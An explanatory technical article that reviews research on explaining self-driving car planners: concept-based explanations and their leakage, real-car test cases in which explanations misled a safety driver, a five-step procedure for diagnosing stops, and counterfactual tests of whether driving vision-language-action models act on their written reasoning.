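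Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable, because no list of concepts is complete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless information about scales gets through another way. In a car, the missing concept might be an ambulance approaching from behind. A planner with no leakage couldn't respond to it, and most people would prefer a car that moves over and gives a wrong reason. Leakage is benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when someone corrects its concepts, and Espinosa Zarlenga trains models to perform well under such corrections.

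This argument is good for driving but weaker for diagnosis. An engineer who asks why the car braked is looking for something to repair, and a leaky unit can send her to the wrong part even if it improves the driving. A partial solution is to have the planner report when it uses information outside its named concepts, for example by giving that information its own unit marked "other". The engineer would then at least know that the named concepts did not account for the decision.

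### Half the effect through the wrong concepts

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, directly tested how much CW-Net's named concepts contribute to its output. Julie Shah, a senior author of the CW-Net paper, is also an author of this one. The team trained CW-Net on two simulated tasks: flying one aircraft behind another and playing a simple car-racing game.

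The aircraft task has two pairs of opposing concepts, "lead pursuit" or "lag pursuit" and "climb" or "dive", and exactly one concept from each pair applies at any time. The researchers took test cases that differed in one pair, such as climbing and diving, but not in the other. They then moved the concept values from one case to the other, a group at a time, and measured how far the aircraft's commands changed. They averaged the changes over every possible order of swaps, as SHAP does. If the lead aircraft goes from climbing to diving and "lag pursuit" is false in both cases, the unit for "lag pursuit" shouldn't affect the result.

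In CW-Net, when the aircraft was climbing in lead pursuit, the "lag pursuit" unit carried 41.0% of the measured effect, more than the "lead pursuit" unit (30.5%), even though the aircraft was not in lag pursuit. The table gives the combined share carried by the concepts that were present. The last two columns are for CCW-Net, the alternative Rountree and colleagues propose.

| Task | Share if spread evenly | CW-Net | CCW-Net without causal training | CCW-Net |
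|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (2 of 4 concepts present) | 50% | 50.0% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Racing game (1 of 3 present) | 33.3% | 33.1% | 87.5% | 89.8% |

CW-Net did no better than an even spread on either task, although it identified the concepts correctly at least 90% of the time. This is strong evidence that a model can classify concepts well without explaining its decisions faithfully. It also means that passing every decision through CW-Net's concept layer doesn't by itself ensure that the active concepts are the ones that matter.

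Nobody has run the test on Motional's planner, which has many more concepts and far more training data. For each unit, the measure counts only comparisons in which that unit's own label stays the same, so it does not show how much the commands change when "lead pursuit" itself switches on. The measure also assumes that an absent concept should have no effect, but a car may reasonably speed up because it is no longer close to a cyclist.

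CCW-Net represents each concept as a vector, a short list of numbers. The vector's length shows whether the concept is present, and its direction shows what form the concept takes. An absent concept's vector has a length near zero, so it contributes almost nothing to the output. Extra penalties during training reduce the effect of absent concepts on the output and train the network to produce all of it from the present ones. The figures without causal training show that most of the improvement came from the structure.

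CCW-Net's gain in the racing game came with a higher error in imitating the original controller, 0.0419 compared with 0.0015 for CW-Net, though both completed the track. Some of CW-Net's precision may have come from leaked information that CCW-Net blocks, but Rountree and colleagues did not test this.

CCW-Net can leak too. On the aircraft task, each concept is a vector of 16 numbers, and the vector's direction can hold details that the concept's name doesn't mention. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that richer concept representations tend to increase leakage. The measure would attribute the effect of such details to a concept that is present, and so count it as a success.

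Errors in the labels also did damage that barely showed up in concept accuracy. When Rountree and colleagues corrupted 10% of the aircraft labels, the share carried by the present concepts in their ablation tests fell from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 96.2%. Labels for 130 million driving scenes would probably contain errors too.

### Faults outside the concept layer

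Even with perfect concepts, CW-Net would explain only how the planner scored its candidates, not why a good one was missing from the batch.

Errors can also enter before the concept layer. Tomov reports that in a test with a traffic cone, CW-Net's display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead when there was none. A concept unit may accurately show what the planner acted on and still be wrong about the road. It directs the engineer to investigate why the encoder signaled a stopped vehicle.

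The backup safety system acts after the planner has chosen an action, so the concept units can't explain why it brakes. They can only show that the planner had chosen a different action. The Rundown adds that the project's page calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios and on one type of planner.

### Explanations from the planner's own search

Some planners don't need a concept layer because engineers designed their steps to be readable. IGP2, a research planner from the University of Edinburgh and the company Five AI, chooses among high-level actions such as "continue", "change left" and "exit right". It first infers where other drivers are probably going, assuming they act rationally. It then simulates many possible drives, each with one sampled path for every other vehicle, and scores them on quantities with clear meanings, such as time to the goal, jerk and collisions.

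*A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) presents XAVI, a system that turns IGP2's search into sentences. XAVI records how often the search tried each action and what followed, and arranges the records in a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one event depends on others. If a passenger asks why the car changed lanes instead of continuing, XAVI looks up what happened in the simulated drives where the car continued. It answers that the car would probably have reached its goal more slowly because the vehicle ahead was likely to move right and turn off.

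To decide which vehicle to name, XAVI compares the car's overall choice of actions, p(Ω), with its choice when another vehicle follows a particular path s towards a goal g:

D = Σ p(ω) log₂ [p(ω) / p(ω | g, s)]

In an invented example, the car changes left in 74% of all simulated drives, including 90% of those in which vehicle 1 moves right and 10% of those in which it stays in its lane. D is about 0.15 for moving right and 1.67 for staying. Because the values differ, vehicle 1 matters. XAVI names moving right, the path with the smaller D, which fits the car's plan best.

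The measure fails if IGP2 predicts only one path for a vehicle, because D is then zero whether or not the car is reacting to that vehicle. Gyevnar and colleagues say that removing each vehicle and planning again would be more robust but could take a lot of computing. An engineer can wait for the result, even if a passenger can't.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested XAVI on two simulated scenes, with ten runs of each from varied starting positions and speeds, and compared its answers with explanations that IGP2's developers had written. In one scene, XAVI gave the expected reason for the car's lane change and also found a possible collision that the developers had not described. In the other, the car wanted to turn right at a junction. When asked what would have happened if the car had gone straight on, XAVI answered in one version that it would have missed its goal because vehicle 1 was likely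 to turn left. But the goal was to the right, so the car would have missed it whatever vehicle 1 did. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that vehicle 1 was not directly responsible.

Even an explanation built from the planner's own records can be wrong about the cause. Gyevnar and colleagues do not claim that XAVI is completely faithful, because they have no formal proof and the network leaves out some steps of the search. They also did not test whether XAVI could diagnose a faulty planner. Their later work, which Rountree and colleagues cite, extends causal explanations to settings with several interacting agents.

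Leilani Gilpin's doctoral research at MIT was on explaining disagreements between the parts of a car. In her approach, each part has a monitor that checks whether its output is reasonable and gives a reason, and a second program weighs the reasons when they conflict. If the camera software reports a drifting plastic bag and the lidar software reports a large solid object, the second program decides which report the car should act on and gives an explanation. This suits a modular car in which one part is wrong and another part's output is evidence against it. If the monitors checked only whether the car's final action was reasonable, they would not have exposed a planner that ignores cyclists, because the car stopped, which was reasonable.

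## Did the car stop because of the object it had detected?

In three of the tests that MIT and Motional ran with CW-Net in a real car, the safety driver's first explanation for a stop was wrong or only partly right. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), a draft of the *Nature* paper, describes these tests. Its supplementary notes describe a fourth event that the main results omit.

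Three people rode in the car. The safety driver drove by hand between tests and switched on self-driving mode at the start of each one. An engineer ran CW-Net and set the destinations, and a researcher directed the tests. A screen showed a map of detected objects, the output trajectory as a green line, and the concept readings as percentages. All tests took place on a closed course or private lot. The experimental planner had learned from 80 hours of human driving, and Tomov acknowledges that it had notable gaps.

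### A stop for a cyclist

In the first round of cyclist tests, the driver switched on self-driving mode while approaching a cyclist, who crossed the road, swayed from side to side or stood still. The car stopped safely every time. According to MIT AeroAstro, the driver assumed that it stopped because it had detected the cyclist.

The "close to cyclist" reading stayed under 1% in every test. The researchers had told the driver to switch on self-driving mode at whatever speed felt safe, which set the car's speed from then on. As the driver noticed the low readings, they began to choose lower speeds. In the first round, the car took a running start from far back. In the second, it started from a standstill, closer to the cyclist.

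A later analysis showed that perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no input features suited to cyclists, so its inputs did not properly describe one. The planner chose trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and the car's rule-based backup systems overrode them. MIT AeroAstro says that emergency braking activated when the car got too close.

The driver was therefore right to be more careful. Halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter, which gives a backup system more room to work. Kenny and colleagues credit the display with making the driver more careful. They may be right, but one driver in one series of tests is weak evidence, since people also become more careful for other reasons.

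The driver first believed that the planner had stopped the car because of the cyclist. The cyclist did cause the stop, but it was the backup systems that reacted. If an engineer had tested the driver's belief by repeating the drive on an empty road, the car would presumably have kept going, and she could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the planner was stopping for cyclists.

### What a reading under 1% can show

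Tomov and MIT AeroAstro both write that CW-Net revealed the planner's fault. According to the draft, however, the display's low reading only made the driver cautious, and the later analysis found the fault. The Rundown reports the same order of events from the published paper.

The display could not have revealed the fault by itself, because the classifier behind it barely recognised cyclists. On held-out data, the cyclist unit detected 42% of the scenes with a cyclist, but its F1-score rounded to 0.00, so its precision was at most about 0.25%. This means no more than about 1 in 400 of its detections was correct. It was right in only 21% of scenes, while always answering "no cyclist" would have been right in nearly all of them. The low reading could therefore have come from a planner that was blind to the cyclist or from a bad classifier. To find out which, someone had to trace the planner's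 inputs and identify which system had braked.

Kenny and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by arguing that a network's failure to separate one concept from the others is itself a diagnostic sign. The classifier can detect only what the planner's frozen encoder has kept, so if it can't learn to detect cyclists, the later stages of the planner may have no information about them either.

This is a good reason to investigate, but the sign of a problem is then the poor test score, not the reading on the screen, and the engineers could have had that score before the car reached the track. The draft also gives more than one possible explanation for the score. Its account of the test attributes the score to the missing input features, while its conclusion suggests that there were too few training scenes with cyclists, or that the training method handled a rare concept poorly. These problems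 need different repairs. Collecting more recordings of cyclists and retraining the planner would not have given it the missing input.

The reply would also produce many false alarms if engineers applied it to every weak concept. The "close to another vehicle" unit had a precision of 10%, and the "approaching stopped vehicle" unit had 20%, yet nobody suggests that the planner failed to register vehicles.

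An engineer could tell which explanation is right by training a second classifier on the same scenes and labels, using perception's object list as input instead of the encoder's output. If the second classifier finds cyclists and the first doesn't, the planner has probably lost the information. If neither finds them, the labels or the training method are more likely to be at fault. Looking up which kinds of object the planner accepts as input would be even quicker.

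The low reading was useful to the safety driver whatever the explanation. If the planner had been working and only the classifier had been bad, the driver's caution would just have slowed a few test runs.

### The stop beside the traffic cone

At another location, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the reason. But the "approaching stopped vehicle" reading peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. Kenny and colleagues proposed that the planner had matched the scene to training scenes with that label and stopped the car as it would in those.

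They removed the cone, and the car stopped again in the same place. To compare the two runs, they took the curves of the concept reading and of the car's speed, and stretched or compressed the time axis so that the curves lined up. They then calculated the distance between each pair of curves. In its usual form, this is:

d = √Σ(aₜ − bₜ)²

Here aₜ and bₜ are the values of the two curves at matching moment t, and identical curves have a distance of zero. The distance was 1.12 for the concept reading and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events.

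This rules out the cone as the cause, since the car could stop without it. But the figure for random events makes the match look more impressive than it is, because two drives along the same stretch of road with the same software should be far more alike than two random events, whatever makes the car stop. The small distances show that the same thing happened twice.

They do not show that the concept caused the stop. Tomov writes that the display "revealed the truth", which has some support because every decision in this version of CW-Net passes through the concept units, and across the tests the car tended to slow down when the stopped-vehicle reading rose above 50%. But the other units also contribute to each score, and Rountree and colleagues showed in simulated tasks that much of the effect can pass through units for concepts that don't apply.

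The braking may have partly caused the reading. The screen showed the concepts for the planner's chosen trajectory, and the classifier's input describes that trajectory as well as the scene. A trajectory that brakes to a standstill resembles how a driver stops behind a stopped vehicle, so it could raise the reading even if the planner had chosen it for another reason.

To test directly whether the stopped-vehicle concept caused the stop, an engineer would set its unit to zero for every candidate trajectory, starting just before the stop, and see whether the planner then chose to drive on. Kenny and colleagues describe removing the cone but not switching off the unit. They also acknowledge that CW-Net can't explain why a scene resembles the stopped-vehicle scenes in its training data. To find that out, they would have had to keep changing things where the car stopped, such as the map, the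 route or any objects beside the road.

### Parked cars near a pick-up zone

The car also kept stopping shortly before a zone where passengers get in and out. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high reading for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver manually drove the car further away from them and switched self-driving mode back on. The reading fell and the car moved off.

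This test used the parallel version of CW-Net, whose concept units control only the display, so the "close to another vehicle" unit can't have caused the stop.

The move itself is better evidence, because the car's behaviour changed when its situation did. It counts against the driver's theory that the zone was stopping the car. But the move changed several things at once: the distance to the parked cars, the car's position relative to the zone and the lane, and perhaps the state of the software, since the driver had restarted self-driving mode. The restart could have mattered, because in simulation the planner had performed slightly worse when starting from a standstill. Leaving the car where it was and driving the parked cars away would have been a cleaner test.

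Kenny and colleagues also fitted a line relating this concept's reading to the car's speed across their tests. They report that the line's intercept accurately predicted when the car stopped and started in this event. That is a correlation, and they acknowledge that the system was biased towards this concept. If a unit reads high much of the time, it will read high during many stops unrelated to parked cars. The parked cars are still the most likely cause, but the evidence is weaker than for the cyclist.

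### The event left out of the results

In the fourth event, the car braked for no visible reason while the "approaching stopped vehicle" concept was active. This looked like the stop beside the cone, but the trajectory generator, the part of the planner that produces the candidate trajectories, had failed. Kenny and colleagues therefore left the event out of their main results.

Their decision is understandable, because CW-Net explains only the scoring of candidates. But nobody in the car could have known from the screen that the generator had failed. An engineer who trusted the reading would have investigated the wrong part, trying to find out why the planner was registering a vehicle that wasn't there. The study tests whether a display helps people find the cause of a stop, so a case where it leads them to the wrong cause belongs in the main results.

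The omitted event also weakens the diagnosis of the cone test. Kenny and colleagues say that problems with the generator raised the stopped-vehicle reading on their larger track. If the generator produced only braking trajectories, the car would have stopped regardless of the concept units. The list of candidates from just before the stop would show whether the planner had a sensible trajectory that kept the car moving.

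### Five checks for a stop that looks right

These cases suggest a procedure for any stop that appears to be correct.

1. **Did perception detect the object?** The engineer looks for it in perception's object list, at the right place and time.
2. **Did the planner receive it?** She checks the message to the planner and also the numbers that the planner computes from the message. In Motional's car, the objects on the screen came from the same scene description that the planner takes as input. So the cyclist may well have reached the planner and been lost there, for want of a feature to describe it.
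3. **Did it change the trajectory that the planner chose?** She deletes the object from the recorded input, runs the planner alone, and compares the two trajectories.
4. **Whose command did the car carry out?** She compares the planner's trajectory with the commands that reached the brakes.
5. **Does the car still stop without the object?** She repeats the whole drive without it, on a track or in simulation, with the backup systems running.

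The third and fifth checks both remove the object, but they can give opposite results. In the cyclist test, removing the cyclist would not have changed the planner's trajectory, but the car presumably would not have braked.

The table shows how to read some common combinations of answers.

| Detected | Received | Changed the trajectory | Command carried out | Stops without it | Likely diagnosis |
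|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Planner | No | The planner stopped for the object. |
| Yes | No | No | Backup | No | The planner can't take the object into account, and the backup hid the fault. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Backup | No | The planner has the information and doesn't act on it. |
| No | No | No | Backup | No | Perception missed the object, and the backup detected it with its own sensors. |
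| Yes | Yes | No | Planner | Yes | Something else caused the stop. |

In four of the five rows, the car drives on once the object is gone, but the planner worked correctly in only one of those four. The last row also needs careful interpretation, because the object may have been one of two hazards, either of which would have stopped the car on its own.

### Removing one object from the planner's input

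Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, present a way to automate the third check. It works on end-to-end planners that keep a separate internal entry for each object they detect. The method replaces one entry with a blank or average one, runs the planner again without retraining it, and measures how far the planned trajectory moves:

rᵢ = ‖f(Q, e) − f₋ᵢ(Q, e)‖

Q is the full set of entries, e is the car's own state, f is the planner, and f₋ᵢ is the same planner without object i. In an invented example, a planner that has information about a cyclist plans for the car to be 8, 14 and 17 metres ahead after one, two and three seconds. Without the cyclist, it plans for 8, 16 and 24 metres. The differences are 0, 2 and 7 metres, so r is √(0 + 4 + 49), or about 7.3 metres. If the planner had no information about cyclists, the two plans would be identical and r would be zero.

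A large r shows that the object changed the plan, but not that it should have. Guo and colleagues tested a planner called SparseDrive on recorded drives. On average, objects that could physically affect the car moved the plan 9.5 times as much as objects that could not. In some frames, though, an irrelevant object moved the plan as much as a real hazard. In one frame, the planner depended heavily on the vehicle ahead and on several objects well outside the car's path.

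To separate the two kinds of object, the method gives each one a plausibility score:

ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω

Here c is perception's confidence in the detection, π is how much the object overlaps the car's path, τ rises as a collision gets nearer in time, and ω is a weight for the type of object. If an object has a large effect on the plan and a low ρ, the method flags it as a false cue. Guo and colleagues built a benchmark in which they knew which objects were false cues. The method found them with an F1-score of 0.92, compared with 0.50 for the next-best method that needed no retraining.

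The score can be misleading when diagnosing stops because it includes perception's confidence. Suppose perception detects a cyclist directly ahead with a confidence of 0.2. With a weight of 1, ρ can't exceed 0.2, so the method may treat a planner that rightly brakes for the cyclist as relying on a false cue. Guo and colleagues also divide each object's effect by the largest effect in the scene. The object with the largest effect then scores 1 even if it moved the plan by only a few centimetres, so an engineer checking a particular stop should use the distance the plan moved, in metres.

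Instead of removing an object, she can add one. A project team at Carnegie Mellon University inserted artificial pedestrians into the front camera images of 144 scenes and checked whether a planner called RAP, with no backup system, planned a trajectory that stopped before reaching them. At 3 metres per second, RAP planned to stop in 70 scenes (48.61%), although it had room to stop in all of them. At 7.5 metres per second, it planned to stop in 11 (7.64%). RAP takes in camera images directly, so these figures don't show whether it failed to recognise the pedestrians or recognised them and still did not plan to stop. It may also have reacted differently to artificial pedestrians than it would to real ones.

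### When the car doesn't follow the planner

The fourth check matters particularly in test cars, because engineers often put extra software between an experimental planner and the controls. Motional's car used a program that *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes. The program treats the planner's trajectory as a rough sketch. It uses perception's detections, the forecasts and the map to work out where the car may safely go, then calculates a final trajectory within those limits. The car can therefore stop for an object that its planner ignores.

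One of the planners Heim and colleagues tested searches for a clear path around stationary obstacles and takes no account of moving road users. With Lab2Car, the car still gave way to other vehicles in all five track scenarios where it had to yield before overtaking, so a passenger would have had no reason to suspect that the planner ignored moving traffic.

Lab2Car can also make a planner look worse than it is. Heim and colleagues combined it with a learned planner called Urban Driver in 1,602 simulated scenes from real drives. When Lab2Car considered only the map, the car had 0.063 front collisions per scene. When Lab2Car also kept the car behind other road users, the rate fell to 0.010, but the average distance covered fell from 214 metres to 112. Someone watching might have blamed the planner for timid driving when much of the delay came from Lab2Car.

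Kenny and colleagues attribute the cyclist stops to built-in rules, but they do not say whether Lab2Car or a separate emergency brake applied them. The same question arises with the parked cars. If Lab2Car had found no safe way past them, the car would have stayed stopped until the driver moved it, even if the planner had been trying to drive on. In that case, the parked cars would have caused the stop without the planner being at fault.

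An engineer can check whether the car stopped because of the detected object by re-simulating the recorded event with the backup's rules switched off. Heim and colleagues did this for the Urban Driver planner. On the track, with Lab2Car ignoring moving obstacles, the safety driver had to take over twice because the planner failed to stop for the vehicle ahead. Re-simulation confirmed that the planner's trajectory would have led to a collision, and that Lab2Car would have prevented it with the obstacle rules on. Those two takeovers are a good reason to run such tests in simulation first.

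Nobody complains when a car stops correctly for a cyclist, so engineers have to search for hidden faults of this kind. They can scan the logs for every stop where the car braked but the planner's own trajectory didn't include braking, then run the other checks on those stops. Lab2Car smooths even good trajectories, so small differences are normal and the search needs a threshold. For example, it could select only stops where the planner's trajectory had the car moving faster than 10 km/h at the point where it actually stopped.

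## Does a driving model's written reasoning cause what it does?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model uses camera images and a record of the car's recent motion to generate an explanation, such as "slow down because the light ahead is red", and then a trajectory. Unlike a caption from a separate model, this explanation may help produce the trajectory. Engineers can test this by changing the text and running the model again to see whether the trajectory changes.

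### How the text can reach the trajectory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each token from all the earlier ones. AutoVLA, a research model, writes its reasoning this way and then continues with tokens that stand for small movements of the car. Every word of the reasoning is therefore an input to the trajectory.

Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, two open models from Nvidia, write one sentence that gives a decision and its reason. A separate trajectory generator then refines random numbers in steps into a path, which in Alpamayo-1.5 covers the next 6.4 seconds. The generator can use the numbers that the language model stored while processing the images and the sentence.

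ORION answers three rounds of questions by describing the scene, listing the important objects and recommending an action. It compresses the result into a "planning token", a list of numbers, and its planner works from that token instead of the words. The paper *ORION* (2025) claims that the trajectory follows the reasoning, and illustrates this with scenes in which the two match.

OmniDrive's trajectory planner does not receive the written reasoning, so editing the text can't change the path. For this reason, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) left OmniDrive out of their tests in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

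Connecting a model's written reasoning to its trajectory output lets the text influence the driving but doesn't guarantee that it will. If the images and the car's own speed already predict the recorded driving well, training does little to make the model use the text.

### Agreement is not causation

A text and a trajectory are consistent if the trajectory carries out the manoeuvre the text describes. The text is a cause of the trajectory if changing the text changes the trajectory. Suppose a model writes "slow down for the red light" and produces a trajectory that slows the car. An engineer replaces the sentence with "the light is green, carry on", and the new trajectory still slows the car. The original text was consistent with the original trajectory but did not cause the slowing. The red light in the camera image probably caused both.

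In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the driving model ORION in CARLA, a driving simulator, and compared the speed change described in its text with the one in its trajectory. The two agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. Within 20 metres of the hazard, ORION's text and trajectory agreed more often on average than those of either Alpamayo model, though not in every scenario.

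They then took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. In 81.9% of the steps, ORION planned to cover less distance over the next three seconds, by 0.437 metres on average. The meaning of the text doesn't seem to explain this, because when they shuffled the words into nonsense, the distance still fell in 81.4% of the steps, by 0.429 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" cut it by 0.846 metres. Of the texts they wrote themselves, only an instruction to accelerate made ORION brake more than usual.

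So ORION's trajectory depends on its text but not on what the text means. An engineer who had inserted only the original braking text would have wrongly concluded that the meaning mattered.

Measuring how often the text and the trajectory change together doesn't show whether one causes the other. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) cites a test by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor data. The trajectory deviated 5.3 times as much when the text also changed. A severe disturbance could easily change both, even if neither affected the other.

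A model's text can also cause its trajectory without being consistent with it. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5's text and trajectory agreed only 13% of the time when it was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car blocking its lane. They explain that the model had slowed to a crawl early, while the instruction in its text was still to slow down. Even so, the text strongly influenced the model's driving.

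### Changing the meaning and measuring the path

Manalu and colleagues separated meaning from wording with a control. They edited a model's text, computed a new trajectory, and measured its average distance from the original at matching points in time. They then did the same with a paraphrase that kept the meaning, and subtracted the second distance from the first:

effect of edit = distance after edit − distance after paraphrase

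Suppose a model plans to be 10, 20 and 30 metres ahead after one, two and three seconds. After an edit to its written reasoning, it plans for 10, 19 and 27 metres, an average difference of 1.33 metres. After a paraphrase, it plans for 10, 19.9 and 29.8 metres, an average difference of 0.1 metres. The effect of the edit is the first average minus the second, or 1.23 metres.

The team tested four models on 799 scenes from DriveLM, a set built on nuScenes, and 349 real driving events from Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV set. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed its decision. To change the decision, they had a language model rewrite it wrongly, negated it, or inserted one from another scene. The table gives the average effects in metres. For scale, the last column shows how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras.

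| Model and data | Deleted | Filler | Wrong decision | Negated decision | Other scene's decision | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
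| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

Removing the text changed AutoVLA's and ORION's plans more than changing its meaning did. Part of that effect may come from the unfamiliar format, since a model trained always to write reasoning has rarely or never planned without it. For ORION, putting a wrong decision in the text moved the trajectory no further than a paraphrase did. This fits the shuffled-word result, but the team edited only ORION's justification for its recommended action, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the general description of the scene mattered more.

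Alpamayo-1.5 reacted to meaning in all three tests, but the largest effect was only about a fifth of that from blanking the cameras. These distances also don't show direction, so a shift of 0.6 metres shows that the wrong decision mattered, but not that the model carried it out.

### Removing the object that the text names

Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images. They erased the object that a model's text gave as its reason, along with the object's shadows and reflections, and had the model generate a new text and trajectory. They did this for 157 objects from Alpamayo-1.5's texts, 164 from Alpamayo-R1's and 104 from AutoVLA's.

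The new texts no longer mentioned the erased objects, so the texts depend on what the cameras show. But the new trajectory didn't always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from moving right around a stopped truck to moving left because of another vehicle, while its trajectory stayed about the same.

To see how often such mismatches occur without editing, the team compared the direction stated in each original text with the side on which the trajectory ended. The two matched in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes for AutoVLA. They matched in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, which is no better than chance.

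AutoVLA's path therefore matched the direction given in its text, even though changing the meaning of that text hardly moved the path. This is probably because the model receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, which can determine both the text and the path.

The poor scores for the Alpamayo models may be partly due to curved roads. In one case from Yu and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning described a move to the left around a bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road bent right. Relative to the lane, the car did move left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the trajectory's endpoint, so they would have counted this as a mismatch. Left and right bends should partly cancel out over 155 scenes, but the typical endpoints for "left" and "right"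 texts were only 0.01 metres apart, so curvature may not explain all of the poor scores.

### Does Alpamayo-1.5 act on its text?

The clearest disagreement is over Alpamayo-1.5. *CausalDriveBench* reports that replacing the model's reasoning text had no effect on its trajectory, and calls the text "functionally decorative" with respect to action. The test used one recorded scene, in which the car accelerated straight through a junction on a green light. It tried five replacement texts in turn: a pedestrian was approaching the crossing, the light had turned red, the car should accelerate, the car should turn left, or the car should turn right. The five trajectories stayed close together, even when the images, the motion record or both were hidden.

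Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite in the CARLA simulator. In open-loop tests on an empty road, a text about a pedestrian shortened the distance that Alpamayo-1.5 planned to cover in two seconds by 0.346 metres, and a text about a car shortened it by 0.391 metres. A text telling the model to accelerate added 0.083 metres. In closed-loop driving, where the model's plans moved the car, it had covered 14.9 metres less after 5.9 seconds with the pedestrian text and 20.1 metres less with the car text.

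The table compares four tests of the model.

| Test | Scenes | Inserted text | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CausalDriveBench* | One real nuScenes scene, open-loop | Five conflicting texts | None described | No visible change |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Two empty CARLA roads, open- and closed-loop | Reasons to brake or accelerate | Model's own text, reinserted | Up to 0.39 m less in 2 s open-loop; up to 20.1 m less in 5.9 s closed-loop |
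| Manalu and colleagues | 349 real events, open-loop | Changed decisions | Paraphrase | 0.48 to 0.64 m average shift |
| Cercola and colleagues | 120 real clips, open-loop | Texts from other clips | None described | Smallest shift along the road of any input tested |

One difference is how the teams measured the effect. *CausalDriveBench* judged the curves by eye. If the text about a car causes a steady extra deceleration, the lost distance grows with the square of time, from 0.39 metres after two seconds to about 0.88 metres after three. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 30 metres in three seconds, so the difference would be about 3%, which is hard to see on a plot.

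The scenes also differed in how strongly the camera images contradicted the text. In one, the text mentioned a red light, but the cameras showed a green one. The empty CARLA road contradicted the text about a pedestrian less strongly. Nguyen and colleagues report that the text has less influence when the visual evidence is strong.

Closed-loop driving amplifies a small effect. The team inserted the text again at every step, so each slightly slower plan slowed the car, and the lower speed then entered the motion record. Cercola and colleagues found that this record influences planned movement along the road more than any other input does, so the model probably braked more and more because the car was already slowing.

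CARLA's simulated images may have inflated the effect, because Nvidia trained the model on real camera images. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper bounds. But Manalu and colleagues used real images in the model's usual format and still found that the meaning of the written reasoning mattered.

None of this explains why the text had no effect on Alpamayo-1.5's path in *CausalDriveBench* when the team hid both the images and the motion record, leaving the text as the main source of information about the scene. The inserted text may never have reached the trajectory generator. The team's procedure did change the trajectories of another model, OpenREAD, once they hid the images, but the two models pass text to the trajectory differently. To rule out a technical fault, the team would need to find at least one inserted text that changes Alpamayo-1.5's path.

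Deleting a driving model's written reasoning is a poor test of whether the text matters, because the model can probably reach the same plan from the images without it, even if a false text would divert it. In *CausalDriveBench*, removing the text made almost no difference to Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory as long as the model had the images and the motion record. Manalu and colleagues also found that deletion had little effect, moving the trajectory only 0.005 metres more than a paraphrase did. The same model's trajectory moved over 100 times as far when the text contained a wrong decision.

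The result from Cercola and colleagues is also less contradictory than it looks, because they swapped texts between ordinary clips, and many of those texts probably implied similar speeds. For example, changing "keep lane" to "keep a safe distance" gives little reason to brake.

The evidence favours a real but limited influence. Two teams measured it in metres on different data, and both controlled for the effect of inserting text. The contrary result comes from a single scene, and *CausalDriveBench* describes it in the main text as an existence proof that applies to that scene. Running its five texts on several hundred scenes, with a paraphrase control and distances in metres, would settle most of the dispute. None of these tests covers Alpamayo 2 Super, the successor Nvidia released in August 2026.

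### A hazard in the text and a late brake

Even when a model's text correctly names a hazard, the model may not brake in time. Cercola and colleagues distinguish three explanations: the model has no information about the hazard, its trajectory generator can't produce suitable braking, or the model has the information and can brake, but the information has too little influence on the plan.

Researchers tested Alpamayo-1.5 on 144 simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead, and compared these with empty versions of the same sites. In 58.1% of samples, the planned path ran into the obstacle. Yet the model's internal visual representations contained information about whether an obstacle was there. When a simple classifier used these representations to compare a scene with an obstacle and one without, it scored the obstacle scene higher 99.8% of the time.

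To test whether the generator could brake, the researchers gave it the obstacle's exact position and guided its trajectories towards stopping short of the obstacle, without retraining. The share of trajectories that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5%. All the remaining hits were at 8 metres, where there was sometimes too little room to stop. In 24 closed-loop scenes where the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle, the ordinary model hit the vehicle in 13 and the guided one in none.

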